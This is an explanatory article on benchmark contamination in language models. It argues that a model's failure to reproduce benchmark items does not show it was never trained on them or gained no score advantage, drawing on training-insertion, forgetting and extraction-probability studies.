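# Does failing to reproduce a benchmark show that a model was not trained on it? Memorisation, exposure and benchmark advantage

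## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known correct answers. Researchers give the same benchmark to many language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, and compare the scores. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes MMLU, for instance, as a collection of thousands of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic and professional subjects, and HumanEval as a set of short programming problems with tests that check the code. Developers quote such scores when they release a model, and others rely on them to choose one.

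The comparison is not valid if a model had the questions beforehand. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) likens this to an exam on which two students score 92%, one by reasoning and the other by using the answer key. The score alone cannot distinguish them. Researchers use the term "contamination" for the presence of benchmark items in a model's training data.

Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data for a benchmark, because most developers don't release the data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the flagship models of 30 developers as they stood in 2024. For nine of the 30, the public had either the training data or a usable account of how much it overlapped with the benchmarks. For the rest, outsiders had to test the model itself. The most common method is a completion test,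 in which the tester gives the model the start of a benchmark question and checks whether the model continues it word for word. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) describes the usual form. The tester supplies the first 40 to 80% of a problem as raw text and compares the continuation with the true remainder, looking for either an exact match or a high ROUGE-L score, which measures how much wording two texts share in the same order.

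Often the model's continuation does not match the benchmark's text. People have concluded from this that the developers did not train the model on the benchmark, or that any such training did not raise the model's score. Whether either conclusion follows depends on how training works and on what a failed recitation rules out.

### How benchmark questions get into training data

Before developers trained models on web data, the person who designed an evaluation generally chose both the training set and the test set, and could keep them apart. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues point out that model developers now choose the training data, while benchmark designers separately choose the test set. Developers often do not release their training data, and anyone can copy the test questions that benchmark designers publish.

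The most direct route into training data is a web crawl that picks up the benchmark's own files from a public repository. Questions also get in through blog posts, teaching materials and write-ups of solutions, and through collections of example questions and answers that developers use to train models to follow instructions. When a tester sends questions to a company's model over the internet, the company may store them and train a later model on them. A developer may also add the test deliberately to climb a leaderboard, but *Measuring what Matters* (2025) considers contamination likely even where developers act in good faith.

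Filtering removes some of this. Benchmark designers can help by placing a canary string, a unique random code, in their files so that developers can find and remove them. But a filter that searches for exact copies misses a question that someone has reworded or translated. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), fragments of solutions, records of discussions and machine-written text derived from the originals can also remain after the exact questions have gone.

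### How a model learns from a text, and how it produces one

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages of training. In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large and varied body of text to produce a base model. They then refine it through further training, which can include supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning uses a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, and rewarding the good ones makes similar attempts more likely. Where a program can check the result, as in mathematics or coding, the reward can depend on whether the answer is right. Developers also use distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger one.

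Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words; "jumps" may be one token or the pair "jump" and "s". After any text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, give the example of "The dog barked at the", after which a model may assign "cat" a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

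Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine these probabilities, so as to lower a quantity called the loss:

loss on a passage = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the actual first token, p₂ the probability it gave to the actual second token given the first, and so on. The sum of the logarithms is the logarithm of the product, so lowering the loss on a passage is the same as raising its probability. Supervised fine-tuning has the same objective, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) stresses, but developers can restrict the loss to part of the text. In *LeakScale*, for example, Singh (2026) trained models on invented test items and counted only the loss on the response. Such training does not directly teach a model to produce the wording of the question. Reinforcement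 learning typically does not either, because the question is only the prompt and the rewarded text is the model's own.

A trained model is in effect a table of probabilities, and producing text from it also requires a rule for choosing tokens, called the decoding procedure. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always gives the same output. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, so outputs vary.

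The choice between greedy decoding and sampling matters for recitation. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding reproduces the passage every time, while sampling reproduces it with a probability of 0.9 to the power of 50, or about once in 190 runs. Suppose a second model differs only at one position, where it gives the correct token 0.45 and another token 0.50. Greedy decoding now fails at that position on every run, while sampling still reproduces the whole passage about once in 390 runs. The first model therefore passes a greedy completion test and the second fails it, even though they hold almost the same information about the passage.

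### Exposure, memorisation, reproduction and advantage

Exposure means that the benchmark item, or a near copy of it, was in the model's training data. Calling a model "contaminated", or saying that it has "seen" a question, means only that it had this exposure. Angulo and colleagues count a copy as near enough, however heavily reworded, if keeping the benchmark out of the data would have prevented the leak. If a medical question derives from a published case report and only the report was in the data, the item did not leak, although the report may still make the question easier for the model. Tuning a model on home-made questions that resemble a benchmark, which *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls benchmaxxing, is also not exposure as long as the test items stay out of the data.

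Memorisation means that the model gives a text a higher probability than it would have given had the text been absent from its training. The definition compares two models, of which usually only one exists. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, put the comparison into a formula:

memorisation of x = average performance on x of models trained with x − average performance on x of models trained without x

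"Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models" trains many models on random portions of a dataset, so that each text is present for some models and absent for others. It measures how far a text is memorised by taking the average performance on that text of the models trained with it, and subtracting the average for the models trained without it. Performance is the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly, though the probability of the text serves the same purpose. The subtraction removes what a model could predict without having seen the text, such as stock phrases and passages that follow a template.

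By this definition, any rise in probability counts as memorisation, and a large rise can still leave a text very improbable. If exposure raises the probability of each token in a 20-token passage from 0.1 to 0.3, the whole passage becomes about 3.5 billion times more probable, but someone sampling from the model would still need about 29 billion attempts, on average, to see it once. Many authors reserve the word "memorisation" for stronger cases. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) refers loosely to an "unusually high" probability, and uses "extraction" for the narrower phenomenon of a model outputting memorised text.

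Reproduction means that the model outputs the text, verbatim or nearly so, under a stated prompting procedure. Cooper and colleagues break such a procedure down into the model, the decoding rule, the choice of prompts, the way of scoring the output and the rule that turns a score into a verdict. Changing any of these may change the result, so saying that a model cannot reproduce a question means only that it did not do so under the procedures tried. Lemley and Cooper note that a commercial service may also filter its outputs and withhold text that the underlying model has memorised.

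Benchmark advantage is a difference between two scores:

advantage = score with exposure − score of the same model without exposure

"The same model" means one with the same design, the same training procedure and the same other data. If a model scores 70% and would have scored 62% without exposure, the advantage is 8 percentage points. The advantage can be zero, or negative if exposure lowers the score. It includes gains that carry over to new questions of the same kind as well as gains confined to the test. Singh defines the effect of contamination in this causal way and separates the question of whether exposure happened from the question of how it changed the score. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), Magar and Schwartz had earlier made a related distinction about what happens inside the model. They distinguished memorisation, in which the model stores an item, from exploitation,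 in which the stored item changes the model's answer.

### The question, the answer and the worked solution

A benchmark item has several parts, and some can leak into a model's training data without the others. For example, an exam question might read "Pens cost 2 euros for three. What do 12 pens cost?" and offer four options, of which B, 8 euros, is correct. A worked solution might add that 12 pens make four lots of three, which cost 8 euros.

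If the training data contains only the question, a model may learn to complete its wording, but the data doesn't show which option is right. An answer key that lists only "17: B" is useless if the model can't connect it with the question. If the data contains the question and answer together, the model can associate them directly, and that association might rely on a few distinctive words rather than the full sentence. The worked solution adds a method that also applies to 15 pens or to pencils.

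Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, base their definition on this difference. They define contamination as any leak that gives a signal about a correct answer, so test questions without answers generally do not count. They still expect such questions to help a model somewhat, as other text from the same field would. They also distinguish leaked answers without questions, reworded items, and items with added material such as wrong options. Under the wider definition of exposure, a question without its answer does count, so a claim of exposure must say which part of the item was in the data.

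Tests for reproduction differ in which parts of a benchmark item the model must produce. In the completion test that Anand describes, the model must supply the rest of the question. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* is stricter and counts an item as reproduced only if the model writes out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. A model might pass the completion test without having stored the answer. It might also fail both tests and still associate "12 pens" with "8 euros".

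### One exam, four different counts

An invented exam of 100 questions shows how much the four properties can differ. Somebody posted 80 of the questions, with answers, on a forum, and a crawl collected them for a model's training data, so the model was exposed to those 80. The other 20 have been kept private. Suppose the developers also train a twin without the forum posts. For 50 of the 80 questions, the exposed model gives the text a higher probability than the twin does, so it has memorised 50.

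A tester now runs a completion test, and the model reproduces five questions exactly. Four come from the forum. The fifth comes from the drawer, and the model completed it because only the words "in square metres" were missing. On the exam, the model scores 70 and its twin scores 62. Exposure turned 11 wrong answers into right ones and three right answers into wrong ones, for an advantage of 8 points. Of the 11 questions gained, two are among the five that the model reproduced.

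A tester who treated every failed completion as a sign that the question was clean would clear 95 questions, 76 of which were in the training data. A tester who attributed only the gains on recited questions to exposure would find two of the 11 gains. These figures are made up, so they are not evidence about real models, but they show that the definitions allow such a case.

On a single question, a model has an advantage if it is more likely than its twin to answer correctly. Each property is then either present or absent, giving 16 combinations. Six are impossible by definition, because memorisation and advantage both require exposure. The table lists the other ten, two of which share a row.

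| Exposure | Memorisation | Reproduction | Advantage | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | no | A new question whose wording the model cannot guess |
| no | no | yes | no | A new question with an ending that anyone could guess |
| yes | no | no | no | Training on the question left nothing behind |
| yes | no | no | yes | The wording has gone, but a skill learned from the question remains |
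| yes | no | yes | yes or no | A predictable question that the model would have completed anyway |
| yes | yes | no | no | A trace in the probabilities that neither surfaces nor helps |
| yes | yes | no | yes | A trace that helps with the answer but never surfaces as text |
| yes | yes | yes | no | The model recites the question and answers it no better than its twin |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | The student with the answer key |

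### Two arguments from a failed reproduction

The argument from failed reproduction to no exposure has three premises:

1. If developers train a model on a text, the finished model has memorised the text.
2. If a model has memorised a text, it reproduces the text under prompting.
3. Under prompting, this model did not reproduce the text.

It follows that the developers did not train the model on the text. The argument is valid, so any fault must lie in a premise. Premise 2 appears in current work almost in these words. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) has models guess missing pieces of test items. The stated reason is that a model that memorised an item should be able to reconstruct parts that cannot be inferred from the item's meaning. The paper therefore treats a lower rate of correct guesses as a sign of less contamination.

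Premise 1 concerns what survives training. Experiments can test this directly by adding known texts to the training data, continuing to train on other material and checking whether the rise in the texts' probability lasts. Premise 2 concerns access. The relevant evidence comes from models whose probabilities show memorisation of a text, and from attempts to extract that text with different prompts, different decoding or further training. The observation in premise 3 depends on how the tester scored the output and how hard the tester tried. Studies of the error rates of completion tests are relevant here, especially those that run the same test on matched controls, texts of the same kind that the model is known not to have seen.

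Few people would defend the first two premises without adding "usually" to each, and the uncertainty then compounds. If a model memorised eight in ten of its training texts, and prompting extracted half of those, a test would detect four in ten of the training texts and miss six. Cooper and colleagues conclude that a failure to extract a text is no evidence that it was absent from training, because models do not memorise everything and prompting does not extract everything they memorise. Anand concludes, more mildly, that a negative result is weak evidence. In principle, Anand is right about any test that gives a positive result more often for exposed texts than for unexposed ones. How weak the evidence is depends on the true rates behind premises 1 and 2.

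The argument from failed reproduction to no advantage can grant that exposure took place. Its premises are these:

1. Exposure to a test raises a model's score only through memory of the test.
2. Memory that is good enough to raise the score is good enough for the model to reproduce the test under prompting.
3. Under prompting, this model did not reproduce the test.

The conclusion is that the model scored no higher than it would have without exposure. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) makes a cautious version of this argument. It tests models on filling gaps in passages from public sources, reports that almost none of the responses came close to the original wording, and argues that memorised content would have produced far more overlap. It also cites differences in performance between models, which it considers more consistent with real differences in ability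 than with memorisation.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* relies on the same step, though less obviously. To compute its "Anti-Hack" score, it counts as wrong any test item that the model wrote out unprompted and leaves the other items unchanged. If the score hardly drops, the paper concludes that the model's strong results do not depend on leaked tests. That conclusion holds only if the items the model did not write out gave it no advantage, which is premise 2.

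The main evidence on premise 2 comes from experiments that measure scores and recitation separately in the same exposed model, and from tests with reworded questions, where a gain cannot come from replaying the exact text. Premise 1 can be challenged on different grounds, because a model might learn a method from a leaked solution and keep it after every trace of the wording has faded. Research on whether such gains carry over to new questions, and on whether score gains outlast memory of the text, bears on this premise. Premise 3 is the same observation as before and depends on the tester's procedure in the same way.

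The converse assumption is that a model which can recite an item must have benefited from it. Neither argument relies on this assumption, but the Anti-Hack score does, because it removes credit for recited items that the model might have solved unaided. Cases in which models have memorised answers without scoring higher are evidence against the assumption, but not against either argument.

The most direct way to test whether a model that cannot reproduce benchmark items also gained no advantage from them would be to train the model and a twin that differs only in never having seen the benchmark, then compare their scores on only the items that the exposed model cannot reproduce. A released model has no such twin, so outsiders have to estimate the twin's score by other means.

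## How training on a text can leave no lasting effect

Training on a text raises the probability the model assigns to it at the time, but training then continues, often for hundreds of thousands of updates on other text. The initial increase therefore doesn't show that the finished model has memorised the text. Concluding that a model was not trained on a text because it cannot reproduce it assumes that the model would still have the text memorised at the end of training.

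### Benchmark questions in known doses

In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) measured how much of that rise survives. They trained language models with between 124 million and 1.6 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. They pooled questions from seven benchmarks (HellaSwag, PiQA, Social IQa, WinoGrande, BoolQ, ARC-Easy and MMLU), held out 10,000, and inserted others, with their correct answers, at random positions in the training data. Each inserted question appeared 4, 12, 36 or 144 times, depending on its group.

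Every group contained the seven benchmarks in the same proportions. The score on the held-out questions therefore estimates what the model would have scored on the inserted ones without exposure, and the gap between the two scores estimates the benchmark advantage. Bordt and colleagues counted the possible answer to which the model gave the highest probability as its choice, so the model did not have to write anything.

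The design fails if training on one question helps with another, and all the benchmarks contained near duplicates. PiQA, for example, includes a question about how to close a cabinet twice, with the answers "push the door shut" and "shut the door". Bordt and colleagues filtered out questions with very similar wording, then checked the result by comparing two models. One had trained so heavily on inserted questions that it answered over 97% of them correctly, and the other had seen none of them. On 10,000 questions new to both, they scored 42.2% and 41.9%, a difference within the margin of error, so training on the inserted questions had no detectable effect on performance on the others.

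The size of the advantage depended on the length of training. Earlier research used a model called Chinchilla to show that, for a fixed computing budget, a model performs best if it trains on about 20 tokens per parameter. Bordt and colleagues express training length as a multiple of that amount. At one times Chinchilla, a model with 774 million parameters trains on about 15.5 billion tokens. The table gives the accuracy of four models at that length.

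| Parameters | Held-out questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 350 million | 44.7% | 55.7% | 69.9% | 95.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

At this length, even four copies add more than 15 points for the 774-million-parameter model. Longer training shrinks the gain. Twelve copies gave the 124-million-parameter model an advantage of 18 points when it trained at twice Chinchilla, but made no measurable difference at 15 times Chinchilla. There might still have been an advantage of a point or two, since differences of that size fall within the experiment's confidence intervals.

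In those runs, the copies were spread throughout training. To see what happens once exposure stops, Bordt and colleagues inserted questions only between the first and second Chinchilla multiple, then kept training on clean text. The model's loss on the inserted questions fell well below its loss on the held-out ones, and then the gap began to close. After one more Chinchilla multiple, or 2.5 billion tokens, the model was still more accurate on every group of inserted questions than on the held-out ones. After five more, they found no difference in accuracy for any group, including the one with 144 copies.

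They also tested a larger model, OLMo-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and whose training data and code are public. They took a version saved partway through its training, inserted four of the benchmarks four times each, and resumed the original training. Accuracy on the four benchmarks rose by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. Scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy no longer differed significantly from those of the uncontaminated model, while scores on HellaSwag and PiQA were still about 2 points higher.

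The smaller OLMo-1B lost 96% of a 15-point gain after 1% of its remaining training. The larger model has 5.9 times as many parameters, and when Bordt and colleagues stretched the smaller model's forgetting curve by that factor, the two models' curves nearly matched. The amount of further training text needed for forgetting may therefore grow in proportion to a model's size, though two models are weak evidence for a general rule.

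### How later training removes the trace

At each training step, a procedure called the optimiser takes a batch of text and calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would change the loss on that batch. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the batch includes a benchmark question, the model then assigns that question a much higher probability. The next batch contains other text, and the optimiser adjusts the same weights to fit it. The benchmark question no longer affects the gradient, so later steps can partly undo the change it caused.

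This overwriting depends on continued training on new text. Bordt and colleagues repeated their forgetting experiment, but after the exposure they trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. This time the gap in loss stopped shrinking before it reached zero.

How quickly the effect of a text fades also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training. When a model sees a question early, the probability it assigns to that text therefore rises sharply, but many large later steps overwrite the increase. A question seen late produces a smaller increase, but little training remains to overwrite it.

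Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured both effects. They re-ran the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining, inserting thousands of documents, mostly scientific papers, encyclopaedia pages and forum posts. The developers' original run served as the control, since it used the same data in the same order apart from the insertions. Banaei and colleagues paired each inserted document with a similar one that they held out, choosing between the two by coin flip. They calculated the effect of exposure as the difference between the two models on the inserted document, minus the same difference on its held-out partner.

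For documents inserted once during the first 4,000 of about 24,000 training steps, exposure raised the natural log-probability per token by 0.084 at its peak, and 21% of that rise remained at the end of training. For documents inserted after step 20,000, the peak rise was only 0.022, but 82% of it remained. Multiplying each peak by the share that remained gives a final rise of about 0.018 for both groups. Anyone who examined only the finished model would therefore find early and late documents equally well remembered, and might conclude that nothing had faded. Banaei and colleagues point out that this match depends on the particular learning-rate schedule.

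Weight decay adds a further effect. Many developers use an optimiser called AdamW, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, in addition to moving them. With γ for the learning rate and λ for the strength of the decay, one step is:

new weights = (1 − γλ) × old weights − γ × (direction based on the gradient)

The contribution of any one step therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − γλ) at every later step. After many steps, the share that remains is the product of all those factors, which is approximately:

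share remaining ≈ exp(−λ × sum of the later learning rates)

Suppose λ is 0.1 and the learning rate stays at 0.0003. Each step then removes 0.003% of what remains of every earlier contribution, so half of a contribution is left after about 23,000 steps and 5% after 100,000.

Bordt and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay in a contaminated 124-million-parameter model and found that stronger decay made it forget faster. In every case, the gap in loss closed faster than the formula predicts, so they treat the formula as a cautious estimate for runs too large to repeat. By this estimate, the first 40% of OLMo-7B's training steps contribute almost nothing directly to the finished model. The same holds for the first 10% of steps for Meta's Llama 3 405B, if Meta used a weight decay of 0.1. Both figures are extrapolated from a very small model. Early steps also influence the finished model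 indirectly, because all later steps start from the weights they produced.

Models forget even without weight decay. Bordt and colleagues still saw substantial forgetting when they trained without it, though it was somewhat slower. *Octen-WebGR* (2026), which concerns models that learn to match search queries with web addresses, also used no weight decay. It found that how much a model forgets depends on the sum of the learning rates after an exposure, the same sum as in the formula above. A larger sum means more overwriting by other text and, where there is weight decay, more shrinkage.

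### What remains after long training

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the contamination experiment on a larger scale. They trained a new version of OLMo-2-1B (1.5 billion parameters by their count) on 210 billion tokens, seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. The run included nine other experiments, and the data for all ten made up 1.8% of the training text. With copies spread across the run, the advantage was about 1 point for questions that appeared four times and 19 points for those that appeared 144 times. In the original study, a model of similar size trained on the Chinchilla-optimal amount gained about 16 and 43 points respectively.

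They also inserted a separate set of questions between the first and second Chinchilla multiple and measured their effect after five more multiples. This time the advantage from 144 copies was still statistically significant. Bordt and Pawelczyk write that the same was true in the original study, although that paper describes the contamination as completely forgotten, meaning that no difference in accuracy remained. Most of the effect had gone on either account, but the replication is a reason not to assume that the effect of so many copies disappears entirely.

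Oddly, the effect in the replication remained significant for 144 copies and for the smallest dose, four copies, but not for the doses in between. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect this is because some groups of questions were easier than others. If so, easier questions could also have inflated the result for 144 copies. Scoring the original OLMo-2-1B, which never trained on the inserted questions, on each group would show how much of the difference comes from the difficulty of the questions.

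A more sensitive measurement detects the effect of much less exposure. At the end of the run that Banaei and colleagues studied, a single exposure had raised the log-probability of a previously unseen document by 0.022 per token on average, making each token about 2% more probable. If a 50-token benchmark question gained as much, it would become about three times as probable. That counts as memorisation, but it would rarely be enough to make a model recite the question.

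The effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. Training on 32 copies of a scientific paper made each of its tokens about twice as probable. The base model was then trained into a chatbot, and 89% of the average effect remained at the stage that corresponds to the released version.

These results are consistent with those of Bordt and colleagues. The stage that Banaei and colleagues re-ran is less than two Chinchilla multiples long for this model, and its learning rate falls to zero, so even the earliest documents were followed by less training that could erase their effects. Averaging over 4,832 pairs of documents also reveals effects far too small to change the answers to multiple-choice questions.

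Traces of training also appear across the texts of a whole training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, 2025) tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. It compared the order in which texts had appeared in training with the probabilities that the finished models assigned to them. In all but six cases, chance would produce a correlation that strong less than once in 100 million trials. Later texts tended to be better memorised. Because the correlation is a pattern across many texts, it does not show whether a model has memorised any particular question.

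### Why the same leak can be potent or negligible

In experiments, four copies of a question can add 15 points to a score, yet 12 copies can add nothing measurable. In *The Contamination Paradox*, Schaeffer, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain this apparent contradiction by the model's capacity, meaning its number of parameters, and what they call its incentive to memorise, which is how much the overall training loss would fall if the model memorised the test. The incentive depends on the dose, measured as the benchmark's share of all training tokens.

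An example from Bordt and colleagues shows how small a potent dose can be. Their 10,000 questions come to about 0.5 million tokens. In the 15.5 billion tokens on which the 774-million-parameter model trained, the dose from one copy of each is:

0.5 million ÷ 15,500 million ≈ 0.003%

They estimate that even a single copy in the smaller run could raise accuracy on those questions by up to 3 points. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, the reported length for Llama 3 70B, the same copy would make up about 0.000003% of the tokens. Matching its share in the smaller run would take nearly 1,000 copies.

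Memorising a benchmark lowers the average training loss less when the benchmark is a smaller share of the training text. If memorising the questions lowered the loss on them by 2 per token, the average loss over all training text would fall by about 0.00006 in the smaller run and about 0.00000007 in the larger one. The larger run also has a thousand times as much other text for the same weights to fit.

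Larger models, however, gain more from the same exposure. When Bordt and colleagues trained models of different sizes on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of the benchmark questions gave the 124-million-parameter model an advantage of 5 points and the 1.6-billion-parameter model an advantage of 20. Llama 3 70B has about 90 times as many parameters as the 774-million-parameter model, so the effect falls by less than the dose does. A claim that a benchmark made up only a tiny fraction of the training data is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's size.

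Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested dilution directly by inserting the same test questions, biographies and book passages into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each set. For the same number of copies, the models trained on more text generally remembered the inserted text less well. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, also found that fresh data weakened the effect of contamination on competition mathematics, where the model has to write out a solution. Even so, Wei and colleagues found that a single copy could raise accuracy on three of the benchmarks in the models trained on 100 billion tokens.

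Memorisation also depends on when the copies appeared in training, which their share of training tokens does not show. Wei and colleagues trained additional 1-billion-parameter models, inserting the texts during only one part of training. The finished model had not memorised the texts if they appeared only in the first quarter, but if they appeared only in the last quarter, it had memorised more than a model trained on them throughout.

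Bordt and colleagues found the strongest effect for questions whose copies were spread evenly through the run. But they placed all copies at random and then sorted the questions by the average position of their copies, so even the "late" questions could have early copies. Moving every copy into the last quarter of the run is a much stronger test of timing.

### What forgetting means for a failed completion test

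The argument assumes that a model memorises the texts it is trained on and that it reproduces what it has memorised. Both premises must hold in the same sense of "memorised", and for light or early exposure they don't. If any rise in probability counts as memorisation, the first premise may hold for most texts, because even one exposure can leave a small average trace. But making each token 2% more probable gives no reason to expect a model to recite the text, so the second premise fails. If "memorised" means remembered well enough to recite, the first premise is false for many texts that appear once or early in a long run. The argument is more likely to hold where a benchmark appears many times near the end of training, because memory is then strongest.

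Most of this evidence comes from small models. Bordt and colleagues trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch, and no model they trained exceeded 7 billion. The largest models are also not always trained on many times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens. With 15 trillion training tokens, Llama 3 70B reaches more than ten times that number, but Llama 3 405B reaches slightly less than twice. In the small models, a dozen copies of a text still had a large effect at twice the Chinchilla-optimal number.

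Their experiments also used multiple-choice questions and measured loss and accuracy, but did not test whether the model could continue the wording of the inserted questions. A model can lose its preference for the right option and still be able to do this, although the closing gap in loss makes that unlikely for these questions.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later model in the OLMo family, describes a search for benchmark text that concentrated on the later stages of pretraining, because late exposure has been found to matter most. This is a sensible way to protect scores, but it doesn't show whether benchmark questions appeared in the much larger body of earlier text. If they did, the model may well fail to complete them, just as it would if it had never been trained on them.

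Forgetting does less damage to the argument that a model gained no advantage from a benchmark if it fails to reproduce it. If the effect of a leaked question has faded completely, the model cannot recite the question and scores no higher from training on it, so the conclusion is true. But a failed completion test does not show that the effect has faded completely. Even a comparison of scores may be made too early to rule out a later advantage, since *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) found that a score gap that had closed during further training could widen again after fine-tuning.

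## Memory that a completion test does not reveal

A failed completion test shows that a model has no memory of a question only if prompting brings out the text a model has memorised. Researchers can check whether it does on models with public training data, by comparing a model's outputs with the probabilities it assigns to texts from its training set.

### How one token can fail the test

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of scoring. The tester cuts a training text into a prefix and a suffix, often of 50 tokens each, gives the model the prefix and lets it produce 50 tokens by greedy decoding. The text counts as extracted if those tokens match the suffix exactly. Each text gets a yes-or-no score from a single output, and developers often report the share of texts extracted when they release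 a model.

One example comes from Pythia 12B, the largest of a family of open models. For the first 36 tokens of a suffix, the correct token was always the model's most probable one. At the 37th, it was the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked a different token and the output then drifted away from the original. If it had picked the correct token there, it would have produced the whole suffix, because each later token was again the most probable given the correct text before it. With sampling, the model outputs this suffix with a probability of 16.2%, or about once in six tries. The exact suffix was more probable as a whole than the text that greedy decoding produced, but greedy decoding chooses one token at a time and doesn't compare whole passages.

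The probability of the suffix, P, is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A tester with access to these can calculate P without sampling, by running the model once over the full text and reading off the probability of each actual token. Over 50 tokens, the product shrinks quickly. If every token has a probability of 0.9, P is about 0.5%. If every token has a probability of 0.5, P is about 10⁻¹⁵. Hayes and colleagues also give the number of samples, n, that a tester needs to see the suffix at least once with probability c:

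n = log(1 − c) ÷ log(1 − P)

For a 95% chance of reproducing the passage at least once, the Pythia example needs 17 samples, and the passage with 0.9 per token needs about 580. The passage with 0.5 per token needs over three million billion, which would take more than 100,000 years at a thousand samples per second. Greedy decoding would still reproduce that last passage in one attempt if no other token reached 0.5. But if another token were even slightly more probable at a single position, greedy decoding would fail too.

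To see how often this matters, Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia on 10,000 Enron emails from its training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while unlimited sampling would extract 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Even the higher figures exclude any email whose suffix contains a token outside the 40 most probable, because the sampling method chose only among those.

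Taking a few samples does not improve on greedy decoding. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, it took more than 17 samples per email before the number of emails with an even chance of appearing matched the number that greedy decoding extracted. Greedy results can also rank models wrongly. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy extraction rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a similar model trained on the same data, but sampling extracted more emails from GPT-Neo for any given number of samples.

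Repeated sampling might produce a text by luck, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the measurement on 10,000 emails that the model had not seen. With 500,000 samples per email, 0.3% of the unseen emails had a 90% chance of appearing, compared with 4.4% of the training emails. Luck therefore explains little of the difference. However, the unseen emails came from a collection for testing spam filters and may be harder to predict than office correspondence.

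A test that requires an exact match also misses memory that shows up as near copies. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) report that the model Llama 1 13B assigned a probability of 14.3% to a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. Greedy decoding produced a slightly different version, which an exact-match test would count as a failure. When that version and one other close variant are counted, the chance of a near copy was at least 36%. Across Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, 1.42% had at least a 0.1% chance of being reproduced exactly, and 2.57% had at least that chance when near copies also counted.

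Chat training can also keep a completion test from revealing memorised text. A developer may train a model to decline requests to recite text, and a chat model given half a question may try to answer it instead of continuing it. In either case, the tester does not learn what probability the model assigns to the original wording.

### Comparison with matched controls

The probability a model gives a text indicates memory only if it is higher than the model would give a similar text it had never seen. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, point out that extraction tests implicitly assume that a model would never reproduce an unseen text. They consider this assumption reasonable for long and complex strings but not for short or simple ones.

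In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measure this baseline instead of assuming it. They collect matched controls, which share the source, format and length of the passages under test, and score every passage in the same way, for example by its probability given its prefix. They also decide in advance what false-positive rate to accept, meaning how often the test may declare an unseen passage memorised. For N controls and a false-positive rate α, the rule is:

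K = α × (N + 1), rounded down

threshold = the K-th highest score among the controls

A passage counts as memorised only if it scores above the threshold. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, K is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest control score.

The rule works because an unseen passage chosen in the same way as the controls is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 5,001 scores. Its chance of landing in the top five is therefore 5 in 5,001, whatever the distribution of the scores. For the same reason, 5,000 controls cannot support a false-positive rate below 1 in 5,001.

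The controls also prevent false findings of memorisation when a prompt makes any text easy to output. When Cooper and colleagues told a chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat a passage word for word, it copied 70.1% of the training passages and 70.6% of the unseen control passages. Because the control rate was just as high, the result does not count as memorisation under the rule.

Cooper and colleagues then applied the method to the base version of OLMo 2 32B. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. They used another 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024 as controls. Each passage had a 50-token prefix.

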